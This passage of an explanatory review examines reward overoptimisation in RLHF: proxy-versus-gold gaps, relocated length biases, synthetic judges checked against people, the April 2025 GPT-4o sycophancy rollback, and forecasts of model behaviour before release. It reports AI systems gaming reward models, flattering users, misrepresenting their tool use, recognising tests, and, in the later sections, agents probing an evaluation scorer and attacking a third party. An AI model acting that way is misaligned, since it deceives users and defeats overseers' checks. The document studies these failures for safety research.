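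In that simulator, penalising changes in the policy's actions, as developers do for language models, failed to improve on the base policy. Slightly lowering each insulin dose changes the actions only a little, but it gradually moves the patient to very different glucose levels. Penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy visits, prevented this. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

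In the language model experiment, a larger reward model served as the gold reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The two penalties differ by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds for the KL penalty. The comparison used the penalty strength that scored best on the gold reward for each method, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't identify. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the larger reward model for comparison, because enough optimisation could exploit it too.

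### Raising the share of hard prompts

Prompt shift alone is easier to bound. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes a stress distribution that raises the share of hard prompts from α to (1 + ρ)α without changing the mix within the hard and easy groups. For a fixed policy, the largest density ratio is then 1 + ρ. In the earlier example, where the mean gap was 0.29 with 10% hard prompts, setting ρ = 1 doubles the share to 20% and raises the mean gap to 0.48, within the bound of 2 × 0.29 = 0.58. Gaikwad planned tests with ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the working paper has placeholders instead of results.

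The paper's main theorem is about something else, the number of comparisons needed to learn the right reward. It considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on hard prompts. After n queries, the learner's loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ),

where γ is the reward at stake on hard prompts and κ measures how informative each label on a hard prompt is. On easy prompts, the theorem assumes that labels are coin flips. Neither ρ nor the amount of optimisation appears in the formula. The loss bound also shrinks exponentially with more comparisons, which doesn't support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

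The set-up also seems to contain a mistake. On hard prompts, labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But in Gaikwad's two-action environment, the better action also switches between the worlds. The two reversals cancel, so labels favour a given action with the same probability in both worlds, and no number of labels could tell the worlds apart. The lower bound would still hold, but a second theorem, that a majority vote on known hard prompts solves the problem, would fail.

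### Removed and relocated biases

Bounds limit how much a gap can grow, but developers also want to know whether a specific repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues study the standard repair for a preference for long answers, which uses the audit distribution to estimate how many points the proxy adds per unit of length, then subtracts them. By construction, the corrected reward model has no remaining linear dependence on length on the audit distribution.

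A policy trained on the corrected reward may exploit another feature instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish a bias that was removed from one that moved to another feature, or from a repair that itself lowers the true reward.

An invented example shows how this happens. Responses have three measured features: quality, length and confidence. The true reward is quality, the proxy is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length from the sum. Suppose the features are normally distributed around zero under the starting policy, and β = 1. Under the ideal policy with a KL penalty, each feature's average then equals its covariance with the reward, measured under the starting policy. Removing length from the reward therefore subtracts each feature's covariance with length from its average.

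| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in true reward | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Bias removed |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias relocated |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses gives identical results for all four, because the starting policy did not write those responses. Even knowing the true reward of every benchmark response doesn't help, because those rewards don't show which features occur together in the responses that the policy will write.

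The argument requires an audit distribution separate from the starting policy. If the audit responses come from the starting policy, a researcher can measure the covariances and, in principle, reweight the responses to predict the outcome. Because of the earlier limit on reweighting, this becomes impractical when the optimised policy has moved far from the starting policy.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring on policy-induced distributions is sufficient to tell which of the four outcomes occurred. The researcher trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares their average true reward and their averages on every unwanted feature. The result follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by changes in these averages. The test is still demanding, because the researcher needs gold judgments of the new responses and a list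 of features to watch. A bias can move to a feature that isn't on the list, and comparing averages misses changes that leave the average the same.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training a 3B Llama model with GRPO against an 8B Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens of response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four seeds for each value.

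| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

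The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy replaced length with confidence to earn reward, and that shorter answers leave out the hedging that reward models penalise. But a length penalty might reduce accuracy by itself, for example by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would help separate these explanations.

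They also tested two published corrections for length bias with five reward models and best-of-n. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within single prompts, however, four of the five reward models came to prefer shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects its choices. For one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

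Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it. Twelve found a higher true reward after optimisation but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies from different model families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) for each policy.

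## Checks of synthetic gold rewards against people

Comparing policies before and after a repair requires gold judgments of new responses, and a model supplied these in most of the experiments so far. Such experiments can't measure the errors that determine whether the results also hold when people judge the responses.

A proxy can overrate an output either because it fails to reproduce the labels in its training data or because those labels fail to capture what people intend. Gao and colleagues describe both sources of overoptimisation and say the main limitation of their work is that it captures only the first. Their example of the second is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More feedback of the same kind would only train a reward model to reproduce the evaluators' mistake more accurately.

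Putting a model in the place of the human judges adds another possible error, because the model may disagree with people. With all scores on one scale,

proxy − intent = (proxy − gold model) + (gold model − human judgment) + (human judgment − intent).

A synthetic experiment measures only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. Human judgments of an optimised policy's responses show how much the proxy's scores differ from people's opinions. To find out whether those opinions match what people intend, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the evaluators' impressions, such as a known answer.

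### How a shared error hides a gap

Let t be the true quality of a response, c an error that both models make, p an error that only the proxy makes, and g an error that only the gold model makes. Then

proxy = t + c + p

gold model = t + c + g

proxy − gold model = p − g.

The shared error c cancels when the gold score is subtracted from the proxy score, even though the proxy overstates quality by c + p. Suppose optimisation lowers true quality by 0.5 points, raises c by 2 points and p by 0.4, and leaves g unchanged. The proxy score rises by 1.9 points and the gold score by 1.5, so quality appears to improve and the measured gap grows by only 0.4. True quality has fallen, and the proxy's overstatement of it has grown by 2.4 points.

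The size of the hidden part is easy to work out in an idealised case. Let the four quantities be independent and normally distributed under the starting policy. The ideal policy under a KL penalty then raises the average of each one by its covariance with the proxy score, divided by β. The measured gap grows by var(p)/β and the true gap by (var(c) + var(p))/β, so the experiment misses a share of

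var(c) / (var(c) + var(p)).

If p and g have equal variance, the share of the true gap that the experiment misses equals the correlation between the two models' errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the experiment would show only a fifth of the gap. Researchers can't work out this correlation from the two models' scores alone, because the scores also correlate when both models recognise good responses. They need judgments from a source that doesn't share the models' errors.

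Models can share errors through their labels or their origins. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model labels the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes along with its correct judgments. This does no harm if the aim is to study how well a proxy reproduces its labels. Shared origins are more of a problem. All the models in those experiments belong to the GPT-3 series, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A proxy may find it easier to imitate a related model than to imitate people, in which case overoptimisation against human labels would start earlier than in the synthetic experiments.

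The same cancellation limits ensembles, because comparing the members' scores can't reveal an error they all share. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) to argue that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, since all the members may overrate the same unfamiliar responses. The four reward models in Dai, Chen and colleagues' ensembles differed only in the random seed, so they shared their pretraining and preference data, and any error from either belongs to c.

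Developers often validate a gold model by measuring how often it agrees with people on existing responses. That agreement rate may not hold for the responses of an optimised policy. Raychev and colleagues' 32B story judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs, but the stories were written by people, not by a policy. On the strange responses that Adv-RM found, one model judge confirmed far fewer failures than people did.

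### Summaries judged by people

Two years before the synthetic recipe appeared, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with people as the gold reward. They trained a reward model on labellers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then used PPO with KL penalties of different strengths to produce policies at a range of distances from the starting policy. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

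Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers preferred them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is the most direct evidence that the rise and fall of gold reward also occurs with human judges. It comes from a single task and an early version of the reward model, so we can infer little from it about how soon other reward models would fail.

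The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by models that had only imitated human summaries, but on about 50% of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the pairs from that policy. The policy had not been maximising ROUGE, so a proxy can stop agreeing with human judgment simply because the responses have changed.

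Stiennon and colleagues also checked an edited test set against people. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people chose between the original and edited versions. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The gap was therefore 1.3 points overall, but 13.8 points on edits that went against the reward model's preference for longer summaries. With a synthetic judge that shared this preference in place of people, the larger gap would not have been visible at all.

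The human figure is also a reason to be cautious about test sets made by editing. When one person edits a summary specifically to improve it, a second person disagrees in about one case in six.

### Simulated judges and the ranking of methods

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, asked whether a developer could choose a training method using simulated feedback and expect the choice to hold for human feedback. They collected preferences over pairs of a 7B LLaMA model's responses to 10,000 instructions, once from crowdworkers and once from language models prompted to imitate them. They then trained policies on each set by several methods. Simulated judges evaluated the policies trained on simulated preferences, and people evaluated those trained on human preferences. The measure in both cases was how often a policy's response beat an OpenAI model's.

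The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The researchers hadn't trained some of the models themselves, and for those only the judge differed between the two pipelines. Without those models the correlation was 0.94, which is more relevant to a developer choosing a training method. Even if that figure covered all eleven methods in the study, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.8 to 0.98. The ranking of methods transferred well, but the study doesn't show whether simulated judges can rank reward models that differ only slightly.

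Overoptimisation was harder to reproduce. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). Yet training on GPT-4's labels could lead to qualitatively different conclusions about methods from training on human labels, particularly about overoptimisation.

A simple model shows how similar agreement rates can conceal this difference. Suppose each pair has a majority opinion, and each person independently follows it with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 66% agreement implies that q is about 78%. A judge that agrees with individuals 65% of the time must follow the majority on about 77% of pairs. The judge and the individual therefore depart from the majority about equally often. But the individual may answer differently when shown the same pair again, while a judge with a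 fixed prompt tends to repeat its answer. A reward model can learn consistent departures as if they were part of the goal, whereas random ones only make the goal harder to estimate.

Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. With this variation and noise, the simulation reproduced the overoptimisation that appeared with human feedback. Coste and colleagues likewise found overoptimisation hard to see until they flipped 25% of their labels.

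Random flips probably matter because, with a fixed number of comparisons, they make the proxy less accurate and give the policy more errors to exploit. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the average difference between votes for the better response and votes for the worse one. When a judge's preference is slight, estimating it equally well then takes about four times as many comparisons.

The flips affect the evaluation differently. If a policy wins a share w of comparisons, flipping 25% of the verdicts changes its share to 0.25 + 0.5w, so every policy keeps its rank. Dubois and colleagues left the flips out of their evaluation for this reason. But the differences between policies shrink by half, so a simulation can rank policies correctly and still misstate how far apart they are. The amount of overoptimisation also depends on how much noise the researcher adds to the training labels,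 so a simulation tuned to behave like people in this respect isn't independent evidence of how large the gap would be with people.

### A realistic setting without people

Dai and colleagues describe one of their experiments as non-synthetic. They trained a 7B reward model on a public preference data set, and it reached 82.9% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then optimised a policy against it with PPO, with PPO using the lowest score from an ensemble, and with their own method, *behavior-supported policy optimisation* (BSPO), which assigns a very low value to any token that would be extremely unlikely in the reward model's training data. They compared the policies at two points in training and converted the win rates to Elo ratings. The starting policy had a rating of 1,178.

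| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

The proxy reward rose with all three methods. The discussion of the results refers to human evaluation, but GPT-4o made the comparisons, with instructions to emulate people, so the experiment replaces one model judge with another. BSPO beat the other two methods with both GPT-4o and the original synthetic gold reward, so its advantage doesn't depend on a single judge. The experiment doesn't show whether people would agree.

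The evidence of overoptimisation is also weaker than the paper's description of a severe decline suggests. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the earlier PPO policy to the later one 52.6% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,400 independent comparisons.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are more consistent than people. In their synthetic experiments, one proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the policy's responses contained only tokens that were plausible under the reward model's training data, and on 58.1% when they contained any implausible tokens. The gold model's scores for the implausible responses may be unreliable too, so a human check would be most useful there. A sample of human judgments would show how unreliable those scores are.

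### From simulated customers to real ones

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is one of the few papers to compare the size of a gain in simulation with its size among people. El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that would appeal to a simulated audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. For each product, the policy wrote two pitches, the characters chose between them, and the policy learned from the more popular one. In the version they later tested on people, the policy also learned to predict the characters' comments.

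Simulated customers preferred the pitches of an 8B Llama model trained with this method to those of the untrained model in 55.9% of comparisons. The researchers then showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. After excluding respondents who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people, of which 520, or 56.2%, favored the trained model's pitch.

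Here, the simulated audience is the proxy, people are the gold reward, and the measured gap is about −0.3 points. The human result is too imprecise to confirm such a close match. If all 925 choices were independent, as El and Zou assume, its 95% interval would run from 53.0% to 59.4%. But 19 people judged each pair, and a pitch that appeals to one of them probably appeals to others. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to between 50.8% and 61.6%. At a correlation of 0.2, the result would no longer be statistically significant. An analysis that treats each product as one observation would show whether the result remains significant.

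The human test covered one task and one of the two main models. Nobody tested the election statements or social media posts on people, and the other model, an 8B Qwen, gained only half a point in simulation on the task that was tested. Training was also brief, with a single pass through the data. The result is therefore evidence that a modest gain in simulation carries over to people, but it does not show whether the simulation would detect the point at which further training started to put real customers off.

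### Whether people are a gold standard

Human judgment has its own random and shared errors. On a sample of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Averaging many opinions removes the random part of such disagreement, but not a mistake that most evaluators make.

An earlier project on summarisation gives an example of a shared mistake. Its labellers liked summaries copied largely from the source text, and they gave high ratings to policy-written summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, a chat room for questions, and regular feedback. This brought the labels closer to what the researchers wanted, but it works only where researchers can recognise a good answer themselves. For tasks on which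 people disagree about good behaviour, Stiennon and colleagues advise against treating researchers' labels as the gold standard and suggest hiring labellers from the groups that the system will affect.

The earlier derivation applies to people too. If the people who label a reward model's training data and those who evaluate the policy overrate the same kind of response, their shared error cancels out of the measured gap. The experiment on Reddit summaries can't detect such an error, because labellers with the same training supplied both the reward model's data and the final evaluations.

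Evaluators could easily miss false claims in sales pitches. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft and flexible silicone, although the product information didn't mention silicone. Shoppers who see only two pitches can't know that. For the model in the human test, the share of pitches that an automatic check flagged as misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The increase is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the check, so it is weak evidence on its own. A version trained on an audience described by age, income and similar traits showed a clearer rise, from 2.44% to 3.58%. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabricated claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. Researchers could test this by counting the false claims in the 49 pairs of pitches and comparing people's choices with and without the product information.

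Researchers can measure evaluators' errors directly on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers, ask people to judge the policy's responses from before and after training, and count how many wrong responses people accept. Suppose the policy is right half the time, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 50% of them, approval rises to 70%. A study that used human approval as its gold reward would record this as a ten-point improvement.

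### Which findings have human support

The finding with the best support is that optimising a policy too far against a proxy reward makes its outputs worse. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against a reward model, people's preference for the outputs rose and then fell, and AlpacaFarm's human pipeline also showed overoptimisation. There is good evidence that simulated feedback can rank training methods as different as those in AlpacaFarm, but much less that it can rank closely matched ones.

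There is almost no human evidence on where the peak lies. The human studies confirm that a peak exists, but they don't test the formulas that Gao and colleagues use to predict its location. One reason is that the curve is nearly flat around the peak, so a test would need many human comparisons. Under the best-of-n law, a policy 20% farther from the starting policy than the peak loses only 4% of the maximum gain. If the best policy wins 65% of comparisons against a fixed reference and the starting policy wins 50%, that loss is 0.6 percentage points. Detecting it by comparing two policies' win rates would take about 53,000 human comparisons for each policy. Stiennon and colleagues' entire public data set of summary comparisons contains 64,832. Fitting a curve to many policies would take fewer comparisons, but it would assume the shape that the experiment is supposed to test.

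The only evidence that synthetic gold rewards measure the absolute size of a gap correctly comes from the sales pitches, where optimisation was light and the human result was imprecise. Shared errors, label noise and the choice of judge can all change the size considerably under stronger optimisation. The measured gap could be too small if the proxy and gold models share errors, or too large if the gold model scores good but unfamiliar responses too low. A developer who needs the actual size has to collect human judgments of the optimised policy's responses.

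## What deployment has shown that tests before release did not

After release, a developer sees how people react to an optimised policy on a scale that no paid study could match. The evidence includes user ratings, complaints, whether users come back, occasional incidents and sampled transcripts, but none of it is a gold reward.

Only some users give ratings, and a user who doesn't know that an answer is false may rate it highly. People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to complain about it. Retention, the share of users who come back, can rise because a product is useful or because people depend on it. Incidents show that harm is possible but not how common it is. Random samples of transcripts come closest to a gold reward, but they have to be judged, usually by another model when the sample is large. For example, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations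 where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier flagged 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One of its criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, so it might also count a justified change of mind as sycophancy.

Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that typical rates of misbehaviour varied more during one OpenAI model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so a change in misbehaviour after a release may not be due to the new model.

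### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that it supported delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

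In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses.

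Changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way. Suppose an honest response leads a flattering one by 0.5 points in total reward, and each of three changes reduces the lead by 0.2. With any one change, the honest response still leads by 0.3 points, but with all three, the flattering response leads by 0.1. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or compares models trained with and without the new signal, so the role of the ratings is plausible but not measured.

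Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

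The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings as one of their metrics. If users rate flattering answers too highly, that error raises both the training reward and the test result.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is still a proxy, because users can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

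### Which test sets could have caught it

A stress distribution for sycophancy needs prompts where pleasing the user and helping the user require different responses. A user might describe a reckless investment and ask for encouragement. Researchers could also submit the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. A much kinder verdict on the user's own essay would suggest flattery. Either test would probably have exposed the sycophancy in the April update if the graders had used a written standard or a list of known faults. If they had only asked which response users preferred, they might have missed it, as the A/B test did.

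Several of the other tests would have been little help. Mathematics problems with known answers offer little occasion for flattery. An invariance test would miss flattery because paraphrasing a flattering response leaves the flattery in place. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, but these users were asking ordinary questions.

Monitoring users' moods might also have missed the problem. OpenAI has used models to identify conversations in which the user's sentiment worsens, and found that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of its guidelines for model behaviour. It uses sentiment to choose which conversations to inspect, not as an optimisation target. Flattery often improves a user's mood, so this search would tend to miss it.

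### Replaying real conversations

Someone has to think of a failure before they can write a stress distribution for it. Williams and colleagues avoided this by starting from a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next response. GPT-5 then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave the researchers forecasts of how the model would behave once released. After release, they checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

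They compared forecasts from these replays with forecasts from a stress distribution, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Over three successive releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the stress distribution predicted 7. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the stress distribution in 16.

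Failure rates on the stress distribution were also hard to convert into rates in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 failed on 4.7% of the self-harm prompts but in only 0.005% of real responses, 940 times less often. For sexual content, the rates were 3.9% and 0.089%, a factor of 44. The researchers therefore fitted a separate conversion for each category, using three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 incidents per 100,000 responses. The observed rate was 11.4, close to the 12.0 predicted from the replays and only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2.

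The table shows some of the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
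| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automatic audit of replayed conversations later found it, so the audit would probably have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour. Forecasting the behaviour's frequency was much harder, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

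Overall, the replays did about as well as a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. OpenAI emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the replays did better in 8 of 11. This comparison favours the replays, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

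Forecasts made entirely before release have not yet shown a significant advantage. Williams and colleagues registered their first set before GPT-5.4's release, and it was not significantly better than either alternative. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. The revised forecasts clearly beat the stress distribution at first (p = 0.006), but the advantage became marginal (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected mistakes in the data, including one that had weakened the stress distribution's forecasts.

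### Changed prompts and recognisable tests

Replays can give the wrong rates because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any remaining difference from the observed rates then had to come mainly from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

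This directly measures how much the change in conversations from one model to a similar one matters, and the effect was moderate. But the observations covered only the second and third weeks after release, so they would miss slower changes in how people use a model.

Older conversations gave less accurate forecasts. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents.

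Tests also differ from deployment because models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, in OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of replayed ones. In two groups of alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. A policy could therefore behave well on a test for reasons that are absent after release.

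### Conversations with many turns

In a long conversation, the policy influences its own later prompts. Flattery may encourage a user to share a bolder plan, which leads to more flattery. The replays can't capture this feedback because they generate only one response. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their graders labelled only the last response, so they could easily miss harm that builds up gradually.

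The density ratio from the theoretical bounds shows why old conversations become a worse guide as they get longer. For a conversation of T turns, with a new policy π′ in place of the old policy π, the ratio is

w = ∏ π′(response t | conversation so far) / π(response t | conversation so far),

where the product runs over all T responses. If the new policy makes each response only 1.2 times as likely, the ratio after 20 turns is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The users' messages drop out of this formula only if people would reply to the same text in the same way. Someone who has learned to trust or distrust the new model may not.

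In real conversations, Anthropic found that Claude tended to become sycophantic when people criticised its first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic built training scenarios from these patterns and had a separate copy of Claude grade the responses. It then stress-tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. These conversations include pressure from earlier turns, which a single-prompt test lacks. However, they aren't a random sample, and the grader, as a copy of Claude, may favour the same kinds of answers as the policy.

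WildChat offers less help with long conversations, because about 67% of Sheahan and Carroll's sample had two user messages or fewer.

### Agents that act on other systems

An agent's actions can also change the systems it works with. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates customer service conversations before release. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration, but it used imitations of every tool that could change a customer's records, so lasting changes to records and other side effects went untested. Nubank therefore still relies on live results when deciding what to deploy.

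Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools used by OpenAI's coding agents. When the model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a judge picked the imitation as the real run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without that access. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have detected the imitation more often.

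Agents can also act on the scoring process. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An experiment with a fixed gold model that only scores text can't reproduce this behaviour, because the policy has no way to investigate its scorer or harm a third party.

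### Measured and inferred differences

These cases provide direct measurements of some differences between tests and deployment, but only indirect evidence of others.

| Difference | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts | Replays on conversations from successive models | Measured over a few weeks |
| Tests that models recognise | GPT-5.2's labels for tests and real conversations | Recognition measured, effect on forecasts inferred |
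| Repeated interaction | Claude's responses to pushback | Observed in real conversations |
| Users who adapt | OpenAI's list of possible forecasting errors | Inferred |
| Delayed harm | OpenAI's concerns about mental health and emotional reliance | Inferred |

Delayed harm is particularly hard to measure from transcripts. The observed rate for emotional reliance was three times the forecast, but it counts responses that encourage dependence rather than people who become dependent. Someone who made a bad decision after a flattering answer might not discover the mistake until months after rating the answer, and the consequences might never appear in a conversation with the model.
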